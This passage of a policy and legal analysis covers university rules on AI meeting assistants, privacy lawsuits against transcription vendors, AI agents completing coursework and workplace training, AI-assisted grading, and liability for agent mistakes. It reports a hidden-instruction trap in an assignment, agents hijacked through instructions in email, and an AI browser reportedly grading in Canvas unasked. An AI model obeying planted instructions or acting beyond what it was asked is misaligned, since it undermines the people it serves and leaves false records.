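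Riverside, Waterloo and Harvard mostly justify their rules by data protection, so a good enough vendor contract could in principle meet their main concern. New Mexico and San Diego forbid an absent person's AI assistant regardless of the vendor's contract. None of the five stops the organiser from missing Thursday's meeting and reading a summary that the host made, checked and chose to share with her. They object to her sending an AI assistant in her place, or to the assistant's software, and leave the committee to decide whether she should have attended.

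### Consent, privilege, records and labour rights

American law on recording depends on where the participants are. Federal law and most states allow a recording if one party consents. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, according to the employment law firm Littler, cited in PropertyCasualty360's *The notetakers are ready to start the meeting* (2026). California is one of them. A single video call may include people under both kinds of law.

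Even under the one-party rule, consent is more doubtful when the person who sent the agent is absent. It must come from a party to the conversation, and someone who sends a bot and stays away arguably isn't one. If no other participant agrees, there may be no valid consent. People who stay on a call after an announcement may have consented by staying, but New Mexico and San Diego deliberately ask for more. The product's design also matters. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that some tools let any participant pause the transcription, while others leave control to the host or subscriber.

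Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in a lawsuit, and the client can lose that protection by sharing them with outsiders. If the university's lawyer tells the committee that its venue contract is badly drafted, and a transcript ends up on a vendor's server, the venue could request the transcript in a lawsuit and argue that the advice is no longer confidential. Whether that argument would succeed probably depends on the vendor's terms. If the host cuts the passage from the summary, it remains in the recording. New Mexico and San Diego therefore forbid capturing privileged discussions, though New Mexico makes an exception for authorised accommodations. Harvard tells staff to ask for AI assistants to be turned off in such meetings. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that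 corporate lawyers have begun removing the tools before meetings start.

Public universities also have to answer requests for their records. New Mexico treats every captured meeting as a university record, open to requests under the state's Inspection of Public Records Act, and San Diego warns that California's equivalent may apply. Journalists can therefore request full transcripts of conversations that would previously have been recorded only in handwritten notes.

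The host can't always delete the record either. New Mexico staff may delete captured meetings only as the university's retention schedule allows. Harvard normally wants transcripts and summaries deleted once nobody needs them, but a host under a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, must keep them. Reviewing the summary may then leave two conflicting records, an approved version that omits the car park and a transcript that mentions it.

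New Mexico warns that capturing meetings may "implicate labor rights" but doesn't explain how. The concern is probably that employees will talk less freely about pay, conditions or a union when their employer will have a transcript. Having someone correct the transcript doesn't solve this, because employees have already held back by then. US federal labour law protects many such conversations, but state employees, including those at public universities, rely on state law for this protection.

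### Lawsuits against the makers of AI meeting assistants

The leading case concerns Otter.ai, whose Otter Notetaker joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls. Justin Brewer, a Californian, filed the first suit in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool*, 2025). The combined case has seven plaintiffs from California, Illinois and Washington, who allege that Otter recorded them without everyone's consent, kept the recordings and voiceprints (templates that identify people by voice), and used the material to train its models. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) groups their claims into wiretapping, unauthorised access to computers, voiceprints, and various California claims over unfair or intrusive conduct.

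Much of the dispute is about who should have asked for consent. Otter's privacy policy made its customers responsible for asking their "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The plaintiffs reply that few participants see the policy.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Otter go ahead. Otter had argued that its bot was an invited participant and worked as the host's recording tool. That defence had succeeded in *Graham v. Noom*, where the software company acted only as an extension of its customer. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper*, the judge treated Otter differently because it allegedly kept the conversations and used them to improve its products.

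Otter also relied on the federal one-party rule. That rule does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), and the plaintiffs argued that this exception covered training on their conversations. Otter answered that its purpose was commercial. The judge replied that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive".

California protects confidential conversations separately, and a plaintiff who described a call with a medical professional about his health could continue with that claim. The judge dismissed the same claim from two others, who had called their conversations only "private" or "sensitive". She also dismissed the claims about access to computers, but MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she gave the plaintiffs permission to amend.

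Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs may proceed with their argument that Otter is a third-party eavesdropper. The headline of National Law Review's article overstates the ruling by saying the court held that Otter "is" one. The court ruled on whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Otter can still dispute the facts. If the court's reasoning holds, a host's legal position depends heavily on what the vendor does with the recording, which is a good reason for Harvard to insist on a contract.

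Fireflies.AI faces two suits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written notice and a written release before a company collects someone's voiceprint. Werman and Frawley's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed on 18 December for Katelin Cruz, concerns an online meeting hosted by an Illinois organisation a month earlier. Cruz had no Fireflies account and had never accepted its terms, but another participant switched the tool on. She accepts that Fireflies can announce its presence, but alleges that it never tells participants it is collecting voiceprints and has no public schedule for destroying them. She seeks $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, on behalf of everyone in Illinois whose voice data Fireflies collected over five years and who had not first accepted its terms.

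Top Class Actions (2026) reported a second suit, by Ethan Fricker, in March. No ruling in either suit appears in press or law-firm coverage up to October 2026. The Otter decision helps both plaintiffs because Judge Lee found it plausible that labelling speakers by name involves capturing voiceprints, but her ruling doesn't bind the Illinois courts.

Written consent is even harder to get when people share a microphone. Mondaq's *AI Meeting Assistants And Biometric Privacy* points out that when several employees join from one conference room, the tool may take a voiceprint of each, so one person's click can't give consent for the others.

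Hosts can expel a bot only if they can see it. Granola, the defendant in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, captures audio from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains the plaintiff's theory that people can't consent to a tool they don't know about. Granola can notify them through chat messages and video watermarks, but only if users switch these on. Waterloo's instruction to remove the bot doesn't help with such software. New Mexico's rule covers capture "by any automated or technical means", so it applies, but the host has to rely on people to obey it.

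Using an approved tool doesn't remove the legal risk either. *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, September 2026) reported a new class action over Zoom AI Companion, the tool Riverside allows. The claim is still unproven, but the university's security review can't replace an Illinois participant's written release.

Some defendants have won early dismissals. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretap claim against the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In July a California court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the software had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. The Illinois case shows that plaintiffs do sue the organisation using a tool as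 well as its maker. Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*, considers it unclear whether such organisations are immune from claims over voiceprints.

### Why a meeting might need people

The better argument for New Mexico's rule is that a meeting needs people who can answer, object and be held to what they say. Data protection can't fully explain the rule, which would forbid the organiser from sending an AI agent in their place even if the agent's vendor kept no data.

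Suppose a workshop organiser sends an AI agent to a committee meeting in her place. The committee wants to move the workshop to a Friday in spring. The treasurer asks whether the caterer will agree, which only the organiser knows. She would also have noticed that the date is Good Friday, but nobody at the meeting does. The chair then needs someone to ring the speakers by Monday. If the organiser were there and said she would do it, the chair could ask her on Tuesday whether she had. If the agent says "I'll ring the speakers", nobody is committed to doing it unless the organiser had agreed to stand by whatever the agent said. In that case, she has made promises without knowing what they are.

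The damage also grows with each absence. If one of ten members sends a bot, it is a nuisance, but if seven do, the other three have little reason to come. New Mexico's ban on requiring people to send an AI assistant presumably guards against a related pressure, since a manager could otherwise double the organiser's meetings by having her assistant attend one while she attends another.

People don't always do these things either. Members sit through meetings with their cameras off, or send a junior colleague who can't commit to anything. So the argument supports requiring certain people to attend for certain items more than requiring everyone to attend throughout. If a chair can't say what she needs from the organiser on Thursday, she has a weak case for insisting that the organiser come.

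### Briefings, accommodations and written views

When a finance office holds a half-hour briefing to explain a new expenses form to 200 staff, nobody has to answer or decide anything, so there is little reason for staff to attend themselves. San Diego leaves town halls and public presentations outside its guidelines for administrative meetings, and Alvernia lets attendees use AI at public meetings that don't involve confidential matters. New Mexico allows capture of training sessions but makes no similar exception to its ban on absent people's AI assistants, which seems too strict for a briefing like this. Even so, the finance office would do better to post one checked recording than to admit 50 bots, each making its own copy of any question a member of staff asks about her own expenses. If the briefing doesn't include questions, the office could send an email instead.

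Someone who is deaf, or who can't take notes while listening, may need a transcript as a disability accommodation. This is an exception to limits on recording and summarising, but it usually doesn't affect the ban on bots sent by absent people, because she is at the meeting and can answer for herself. The accommodation is harder to manage when a colleague objects to the transcript.

At New Mexico, nobody may object to recording under a documented accommodation, while at San Diego an objection prevails and the host may have to provide an alternative, such as a human notetaker or a summary with action items. State law may explain part of the difference, because California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and New Mexico doesn't. Harvard sends people with this conflict to an accommodations coordinator.

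New Mexico's rule better protects the employee who needs the transcript, who shouldn't have to depend on her colleagues' goodwill. But it overrides New Mexico's ban on capturing discussions of health data or legal advice, where a colleague may have a serious reason to object. San Diego's definition of capture avoids this conflict in some cases because it excludes captions that leave no stored transcript. A deaf member can then follow the discussion live, though captions don't help somebody who needs notes afterwards.

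New Mexico's procedure can also reveal that the person it accommodates has a disability. If the host doesn't plan to capture the meeting, or an unknown AI assistant joins, the host must announce that outside AI assistants may stay only as disability accommodations. Bots often carry their user's name, as in Harvard's example of "Michael's OtterPilot". If Michael's bot stays after the announcement, everyone on the call can infer that Michael has a disability. If everyone consents, the host can avoid this by running a transcript and sharing it with the whole group.

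Written views from an absent member are the hardest case for a strict rule, because committees already accept them. The organiser can email the chair on Wednesday to say that she opposes a spring date and why. The members then know what she thinks and can hold her to it, but they can't question her, and she can't respond if the discussion changes direction. If an AI agent reads the same email aloud on Thursday, it adds nothing except perhaps a recording. If it also composes answers from her old messages, the committee can no longer tell which opinions are hers.

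A rule could let the AI agent give only the statement she approved and answer every question with "she'll reply by email". It could also let the AI agent text her the question and wait for her answer, in which case she is taking part in the meeting herself, with delays, while at the dentist. Votes need a tighter limit. She may have approved a vote against moving the workshop to a Friday in spring, but if the committee amends the motion to a Friday in June, nobody knows how she would vote, and the AI agent shouldn't vote for her.

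## Giving coursework, teaching and training to an AI agent

A student needs to answer a graded quiz herself, because the grade is meant to show what she can do. Instructors have more room to delegate, since universities already let teaching assistants grade for them. Compulsory workplace training is less clear-cut, because employers usually see only a completion record.

### How an AI agent takes a course

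Most universities run courses through a learning platform, such as Canvas or Brightspace, where instructors post materials, collect work and record grades. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by David Wiley, an education technologist, in which OpenAI's AI agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short submission. The student only has to give the agent her password, or a browser where she is already logged in, and an instruction such as "complete my quiz".

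California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper on online courses at the state's community colleges, explains why colleges rarely notice AI agents doing coursework. An agent can present itself to the platform as an ordinary browser such as Chrome, so the platform's records look much like those of a student at work. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that there is no fail-safe way to block these agents. Some educators have asked AI companies to make their agents identify themselves inside courses, but the companies have resisted, citing privacy and security. Over half of American college students took at least one online class last year.

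Einstein, the best-known product of this kind, lasted less than a week. It came from a small company called Companion, whose website, quoted in Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*, said it had "a full virtual computer with a browser". Companion promised that Einstein would log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. The Cheat Sheet's *(424) LMS Killer Einstein Rebrands, In Hours, Then Dies* compared archived copies of the site from one Tuesday in February 2026. In the morning the site described Einstein as solving assignments and submitting them "directly", and by the afternoon as a "personal tutor" that guided students step by step. Companion took the site down on 26 February.

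As far as the evidence shows, colleges didn't force the withdrawal. Companion's chief executive, Advait Paliwal, told Times Higher Education (*Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns*, 2026) that he had received a cease-and-desist letter from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to an Inside Higher Ed report excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), he attributed such a letter to Instructure, which owns Canvas. Both may have written to him, but the trademark explanation is better supported because CMG publicly accused Companion of trademark violations.

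It is also unclear how well Einstein worked. Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, asked in The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race* whether it was "even real". Michelle Kassorla, an educator who tried it, concluded that it was a thin layer over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and feared that it could access everything on her son's computer (Downes quotes her account). Colleges can take little reassurance from Einstein's failure, because general-purpose AI agents can do the same things. Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, notes that anyone can now build a cheating tool by describing it to an AI model. He names a successor called Silent Student.

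### The rules for students

Colleges responded with two kinds of rule, one about the work and one about the login.

California Virtual Campus recommends that academic honesty policies and every course syllabus explicitly cover AI agents and "digital impersonation". In a statement on Instructure Community, Instructure similarly calls it academic dishonesty to use a person or a tool to pose as the student. The University of Missouri System forbids generative AI in coursework unless the instructor clearly allows it, so a student who uses it without permission breaks the rules even if the syllabus never mentions AI.

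The login rules are easier to apply because the university doesn't have to show who wrote an answer. The University of Iowa's *Awareness of Agentic AI* treats giving an AI agent one's login details as a breach of the acceptable-use policy for university technology. It also warns that the agent can then see the course roster and other students' discussion posts. Brock University in Canada has the same rule. Its *Guidance to Instructors concerning Agentic AI and Summative Assessment* (2025) says that unauthorised use of AI breaks the academic integrity policy, and that any user who opens the learning platform, Brightspace, through an AI agent also breaks the IT policy. So a student whose instructor permits AI for an essay may draft it with a chatbot, but may not have an AI agent submit it through Brightspace.

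Technical controls help less. Instructure advised colleges to let only administrators create access tokens, the keys that allow a program to read or change a Canvas account without using its web pages. California Virtual Campus wants student tokens eliminated except when absolutely necessary. But an AI agent that works through a browser, as Einstein was advertised as doing, needs no token, so Foothill College faculty asked for Canvas to detect and block automated activity.

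Catching students afterwards is unreliable too. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* reports that Timothy Paustian, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, caught 60 of 350 students by hiding an instruction in an assignment that told any AI system to mention the colour orange. Current models ignore such instructions, and careful students delete them. Software meant to detect AI-written text leads to false accusations, and some accused students have sued.

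### Why the student's own check doesn't help

Suppose an AI agent fills in a twenty-question quiz for two students, and each reads every answer before submitting the quiz. Unaided, the stronger student would score 18 and the weaker one 10. The agent gets 19 right. The stronger student corrects its mistake and scores 20, while the weaker one finds nothing wrong and scores 19. Checking made the submitted answers more accurate, but it made the grades a worse measure of what the students know. The eight-mark gap between them has shrunk to one, and the instructor of the next course, which assumes this material, will think both are ready.

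The stronger student used real knowledge to find the error. A course could test that skill by giving everyone the same AI-written answers with planted mistakes and grading how many each student finds. But her instructor set a different test, and her approval of the answers doesn't change what the grade is supposed to measure.

Brock classifies assessments by what the university can verify. An assessment is "secure" if the university can be fairly confident that the student followed the rules and can verify that she completed the task, as in a supervised exam or a laboratory placement. It is "open" if the university may be unable to verify this, as with an essay written at home. A student's assurance that she checked an AI agent's work does not let the university verify what she could have done without the agent.

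Practice work is different, because nobody relies on it as proof of ability. Brock calls it formative assessment, work set mainly to give students feedback as they learn. A student who has an AI agent do her practice quizzes mostly harms herself, though her instructor also loses a way to find out what the class hasn't understood. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, those with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participated much less on the learning platform. The estimate for all courses was smaller and only marginally significant, and a tutor isn't an AI agent that submits work, so the trial gives only indirect reason for concern.

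Paliwal defended Einstein by comparing students to horses, which he thought became freer once cars pulled the loads. The comparison fails because a horse pulled a cart to deliver the load, whereas an instructor who sets an essay on the French Revolution doesn't need the essay itself. Taiyo Inoue, a professor quoted by Deseret News (2026), worries that students who hand over all their thinking weaken the degree as a signal to everyone else who relies on it. Paliwal is right, though, that some assignments were never worth much. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a related conclusion in August 2026, and *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that it wants faculty to be able to change their courses without "multi-committee, year-long review processes".

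### Moving the weight to supervised work

Brock advises instructors to shift marks from online quizzes and discussion posts towards supervised exams, oral assessments and practical work. It also requires at least three assessments in a course, none of which can count for more than 50 per cent.

Suppose a student's AI agent earns 95 per cent on all the unsupervised work in a course with a pass mark of 50. If one supervised exam counts for half, she already has 47.5 marks and needs only 5 per cent in the exam to pass. If two supervised assessments together count for 80 per cent, she starts with 19 marks and needs about 39 per cent across the two. Adding one on-campus exam worth half the marks therefore does little to stop her from passing. Requiring students to pass the supervised part as well would work better than either weighting.

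California Virtual Campus warns that a return to in-person or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults, disabled students and people who depend on online courses. Remote exam-monitoring software avoids travel to an exam room, but Constantin (2026) notes in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk. For small courses, Missouri suggests a simpler measure, a recording of under five minutes in which students explain how they did the work or why they chose a wrong answer. Students could read out an AI-written script, as Paustian warns about video debates, so a short live conversation would be better evidence where the class is small enough.

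### Grading and feedback

A human check can do some good when an AI agent grades essays, because a competent colleague can grade them in the instructor's place. But whoever stands in for the instructor must be qualified, and students are entitled to expect that someone qualified has read their work.

According to Missouri's guidance, Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, "is said to have" logged in to Canvas and begun grading and writing feedback without anyone asking. The guidance names no instructor or course, and its wording suggests hearsay. The incident is plausible because an AI agent in an instructor's browser can do whatever the instructor can do, including changing grades. Missouri tells staff not to open Canvas in an unapproved browser of this kind.

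Canvas now has an AI agent, IgniteAI Agent, which instructors in the United States and Latin America can use to update course settings or materials with a single instruction. Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* lists deliberate limits. The agent won't grade student work or change the gradebook, it can do only what the instructor has permission to do, and the instructor approves all content and changes before students see them. Some other limits, such as its inability to work across many courses at once, are unfinished features.

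These limits cover only one product, though. Since 18 April 2026, Canvas has also offered a tool that scores written work against the instructor's grading criteria (a rubric) and drafts comments. According to Instructure (2026), it is off by default and instructors can adjust its suggestions before releasing grades. Instructure's *Speed meets substance* calls the tool "human-in-the-loop by design" because the instructor can review or rewrite every suggestion. Neither description mentions anything that would stop an instructor from approving a grade without opening the essay. A university can adopt some of Canvas's AI features without this one, as the University of Colorado Boulder did in its trial from March to June 2026 (*Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview*, 2026).

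The University of Missouri considered a stricter rule, under which educators "may not employ AI tools to determine grades on student work" and are solely responsible for grades. Mondelli (2026), in *Supporting Teaching & Learning at AI-Forward Institutions*, reproduces the proposal, which her subcommittee submitted to the university's AI committee on 20 March 2026. The proposal's reasons are possible bias, obscure reasoning and the need for clear accountability. The committee was reviewing it in April, and the university does not appear to have published an outcome since. On 2 April, Faculty Council approved a companion rule, a scale that labels each graded assignment from 0 (no AI) to 3 (AI may help with larger tasks).

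Much depends on the meaning of "determine", just as Montana's proposed ban on delegating grades depends on one word. If an instructor reads an essay, decides it deserves a B and then sees that the software also suggests a B, it would be odd to say that the software determined the grade. It probably did if she had no view before seeing the suggestion. The subcommittee also drafted separate guidance that permits AI-assisted feedback with approved tools, human judgment, openness with students and regular audits. The university has been piloting a private system called Show-Me AI, and according to The Maneater, faculty can upload student work to it for grading. Unless "determine" is read narrowly, Missouri would be supplying a tool for something its policy forbids.

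The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026) objects to automated grading on other grounds. It argues that grading is how teachers find out whether students are learning, and that part of the skill may be impossible to put into a rubric, so a system could meet every metric while very little education takes place. Instructure counters that large courses with several graders already produce uneven marks and late feedback. Both can be right, because an instructor with 300 students who starts from an AI's draft grades may mark more consistently but know less about what those students misunderstood.

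### Student records and the interaction rule

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally prohibits colleges that receive federal money from disclosing identifiable student records without the student's written consent. An exception lets a college share records with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, provided the college directly controls how the contractor uses the records. Canvas's own AI tools can fit that exception because the college has a contract with Instructure, the company that makes Canvas. An instructor's personal subscription to an AI browser involves no such contract, so Iowa warns that an instructor who lets one into Canvas exposes protected records. FERPA applies to colleges, not students, so a student whose AI agent copies the class roster breaks her college's rules but probably not FERPA.

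The contract doesn't guarantee that student data will be safe. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) used its FERPA powers to demand details of a security breach from Instructure, including how many students were affected, and criticised the company's reported agreement to pay a ransom. Enforcement rests with the department, since the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue under the Act.

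Online courses face a further rule, and it limits how far an instructor can step back. For students to receive ordinary federal aid, an online course must support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. Otherwise it counts as a correspondence course, which attracts less aid, and a college can lose access to federal aid altogether if half its courses or students fall into that category. Under the department's regulations, interaction is substantive if it engages students in teaching, learning and assessment and includes at least two of these:

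- direct instruction
- assessing coursework or giving feedback on it
- answering questions about the course content
- leading a group discussion of the content
- another activity that the college's accreditor has approved.

Interaction between students and an instructor is regular if it is available on a predictable schedule and the instructor monitors students' progress and promptly helps those who need it. An instructor is a person who is responsible for delivering the content and has the qualifications the accreditor requires.

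Suppose an instructor sets up an AI agent that posts weekly summaries, answers questions, grades quizzes and comments on essays, and she logs in once a month to approve the grades. Three or four items on the list happen every week, but she does almost none of them. Software has no accredited qualifications, so on a plain reading the agent's exchanges with students don't count. If she reads the essays and edits the comments before sending them, she has a much better claim to be giving feedback. The regulations don't mention AI or specify how much of a comment she must write. The *Faculty Handbook* of Aspen University, in the US, lets AI-generated reminders, tutoring and replies supplement contact between faculty and students, which fits the rule well.

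In 2017 the US Department of Education's inspector general found that many courses at Western Governors University failed the test for regular and substantive interaction between students and instructors, and recommended that the university return about $713 million in federal student aid. In 2019 the department decided not to demand the money, and it has since rewritten the definitions. The case therefore shows how large a repayment claim could be, but it is weaker evidence that a university would have to pay.

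A student's use of an AI agent doesn't by itself put the college in breach, because the college has to offer the interaction but can't make a student want it. The agent does undermine the monitoring, because a student who has stopped learning still looks engaged if her software posts twice a week, and the instructor has no reason to contact her.

Students have objected to automated teaching too. Missouri mentions cases around the country in which students dropped classes and asked for refunds because instructors had used generative AI to create materials, grade or give feedback, but it gives no numbers or outcomes. These complaints will be stronger where the college has promised that a person will do the grading, and students will probably quote a published rule like Aspen's. Students also want to know the rules in advance. A November 2026 headline from Palmer (2026), in *New in AI*, reads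 "EIU Students Want Rules", referring to rules for faculty.

### Mandatory training at work

In August 2025 Ethena, a company that sells compliance training, gave ChatGPT's AI agent a link to a harassment course and told it to complete the course. According to Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training*, the agent waited for a video to load, played it and answered the questions, changing one answer from "no" to "yes" before submitting. Ethena told HR Brew that it had tested several vendors' courses and found the problem "widespread".

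Ethena profits from alarm about other companies' courses, and another training firm told Radical Compliance that its own system would make using an AI agent to complete training too difficult to be worthwhile. Nobody has published a count of employees who do this, and Ethena's vice president of marketing thought in 2025 that few did. People cheated on training long before AI agents, including at large audit firms, but an agent lets them do it without a helpful colleague or any programming skill.

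### What a false completion record does to the employer

American employers keep training records partly as evidence for lawsuits. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee but takes no formal action against them, such as dismissal. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure or otherwise avoid harm. Employers often use training records to help prove both points.

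Suppose the harasser was a supervisor whose AI agent took his course. The employer produces a certificate showing that he completed it in March. The employee's lawyer then learns that the agent took it, either from the platform's logs or by asking the supervisor under oath what the course covered. The employer can still argue that it acted reasonably, because it chose a decent course, required everyone to take it and had no reason to suspect him. The defence depends on whether the employer took reasonable care, which one employee's deception doesn't settle.

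The employer's position is much worse if it had warning signs. If 200 managers each finished a forty-minute course in six minutes and nobody investigated, the records would help the employee show that the employer cared about certificates, not training. A court would also doubt the employer's other records.

Under the second part of the defence, a harassed employee who had sent an AI agent through the course might say that she never learned how to complain. The employer would answer that it told her and she chose not to listen. That reply is fairly strong, and it would be stronger if she had also received the complaint procedure another way, such as on paper when she was hired.

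Some laws require the training itself. California makes employers with five or more staff provide two hours of harassment training to supervisors and one hour to other employees every two years. A false record of that training may conceal a breach of the statute as well as weaken a defence. Radical Compliance also raises the cases of a company that promised regulators better training as part of a money-laundering settlement and an aircraft manufacturer whose insurers assume that staff have taken their safety courses. Skipped safety training is the more serious problem because it can lead to injuries. American rules for forklift drivers partly address this by requiring employers to provide practical training and evaluate the driver's performance in the workplace, in addition to formal instruction. An AI agent could pass the online module but couldn't complete the practical evaluation.

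### What employers can do about it

Radical Compliance's *More on AI Agents Taking Employee Training* recommends a policy requiring staff to take training themselves, and a declaration within the course that they aren't using AI. These measures won't stop a determined employee, but they make it easier to discipline anyone who breaks the rule. Because an AI agent can tick the declaration box, it is safer to have employees sign the promise separately, once a year, outside the training platform.

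Employers can also look for sudden rises in completion, identical completion times, jumps in correct answers and near-identical written responses. These signs can be misleading, because honest employees who watch the same forty-minute video will all take a little over forty minutes, and a clearer course will raise everyone's scores. Comparing training results with what happens at work, as Radical Compliance suggests, is more informative. If scores rise but complaints and control failures don't fall, people aren't learning much from the course, whether or not an agent is taking it for them.

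Ethena's chief technology officer advises employers to ask why staff skip the training rather than enter an arms race. Ethena sells more engaging courses, so the advice serves its interests, but it is sensible for low-risk topics. For a course on handling solvents, an employer should care much less about engagement and should watch people handle them.

### Hard cases

University of Mount Union's *Faculty and Instructional Staff Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires instructors to review both the AI output and the full student work before giving any feedback. Aspen also requires faculty to review the underlying work. An instructor who has Canvas draft scores and comments for 120 essays would break Mount Union's policy if she released them after reading only the drafts.

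That requirement limits how much time an AI grader can save her. If reading an essay takes ten minutes and writing comments takes five, grading all 120 takes 30 hours. With drafted comments that take two minutes to correct, the work takes 24 hours, which saves her six. If she reads only the drafts, she finishes in four hours. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from not reading the essays, which Mount Union doesn't allow. She would do better to settle on a grade before opening the draft, for the same reason that a recruiter should read an application before seeing its score. If she does that, her grading seems to conflict little with Missouri's proposed ban, and she could switch off the suggested scores and keep only the drafted comments.

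Suppose a student who can't use a mouse has an AI agent click for her. She reads each question, says "B for question four", and the software selects B. The answers are hers, just as they are when a disabled student dictates to a human scribe, which universities already allow. It would be cheating for a scribe to suggest answers, or for her to get them from the software. This is consistent with American disability law, under which colleges must make reasonable adjustments but needn't change what a course fundamentally requires. Having the agent also reword questions in simpler language is probably fine in a biology quiz, but it defeats the purpose of a reading test.

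The published rules fit her badly. Brock's IT rule covers any user who opens its platform through an AI agent, whatever the agent does, and software built to detect automated clicking could flag her every week. She needs written permission in advance and, ideally, an approved tool that can click for her but can't answer questions. If she has to use a general-purpose AI agent, a log of her instructions would let her show who chose each answer.

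In the last case, an employee who has taught harassment law for ten years sends an AI agent through the basic course. She may know more than whoever wrote it, so she misses little except anything new, such as a change in whom to report to. But the employer's record is false, because it shows that she took a course she never opened. HR Brew suggests letting employees skip a course by passing a test on it. The employer then gets an accurate record and she saves most of the hour, provided she takes the test herself, under some supervision, and reads a short note on what has changed since last year. This doesn't work where a statute sets the hours of training, as California's does, so there she has to take the course.

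## Who answers for what an AI agent does

An employee who has an AI agent complete her harassment training leaves her employer with a false record, produced by software the employer may never have approved. If a court asks about that record, the employee, the employer or the company that sold the software has to answer for it. The deployer is the usual candidate. The argument for choosing it is good but has gaps, which different areas of law fill differently.

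### The case for holding the deployer liable

The argument that an organisation should bear the loss when its AI agent makes a mistake has four premises. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't answer for its own mistakes. The organisation chose the agent and gave it the power to act. Other people reasonably relied on what the agent did. The organisation could have checked the agent's work.

Suppose the workshop organiser's AI agent emails forty people the wrong date, and one of them, a speaker, buys a non-refundable $180 train ticket.

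Someone harmed by an AI agent can't sue the agent itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and rules them out as legal agents. Legislatures gave companies legal personality because it was useful, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. But a company has assets and directors, while an AI agent would have only the money its deployer put aside for it, so the deployer could limit its liability by putting aside very little. The agent's lack of legal personality also doesn't settle whether the deployer or the vendor is liable, since both are legal persons.

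The university chose the AI agent but didn't choose this mistake. The vendor built the software, and the university can't inspect the model, but the vendor didn't decide that the software should email forty outsiders without stopping. The university set the permissions or let the organiser set them. If the university had banned the product and the organiser connected it anyway, the ban would give the university limited protection, because employers usually remain liable for employees who do their jobs in a forbidden way. The university would have a better excuse if a stranger hijacked the agent through instructions hidden in an email. That excuse is weaker where the organisation knew of the risk, and the University of Kansas has warned its own staff about this kind of attack.

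The speaker reasonably relied on an email from a university address. But many people harmed by automated decisions, such as job applicants rejected by software, never relied on anything. Reliance matters for claims about statements and unauthorised promises, but other claims don't require it. The argument therefore needs the reliance premise in the speaker's case and can drop it in some others.

The weakest premise is that the organisation could have checked the agent's work. In Anthropic's test, only 14 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command. If a diligent reviewer would probably have missed the error, then the lack of a reviewer didn't cause the harm. One reply is that the organisation could have taken other precautions. The university could have had the AI agent send four of the forty emails first, or removed its ability to send email. If no precaution would have worked, it could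 have chosen not to use the software.

That last reply no longer depends on fault. The university would pay because it gets the benefit and can absorb $180 more easily than the speaker can. The real disagreement is over who should bear the loss when a careful organisation's AI agent goes wrong. The law of negligence leaves the loss with the speaker, while the law on employees puts it on the organisation, however careful it was.

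### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision depended on a customer's reliance on a chatbot's advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, by Hong and Foster, recounts that the website's chatbot told customers they could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days, and linked to the airline's page on the subject. Under the rule on that page, however, customers could not claim the fare for a trip they had already taken. Moffatt paid full price, applied for a partial refund, and got nothing. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

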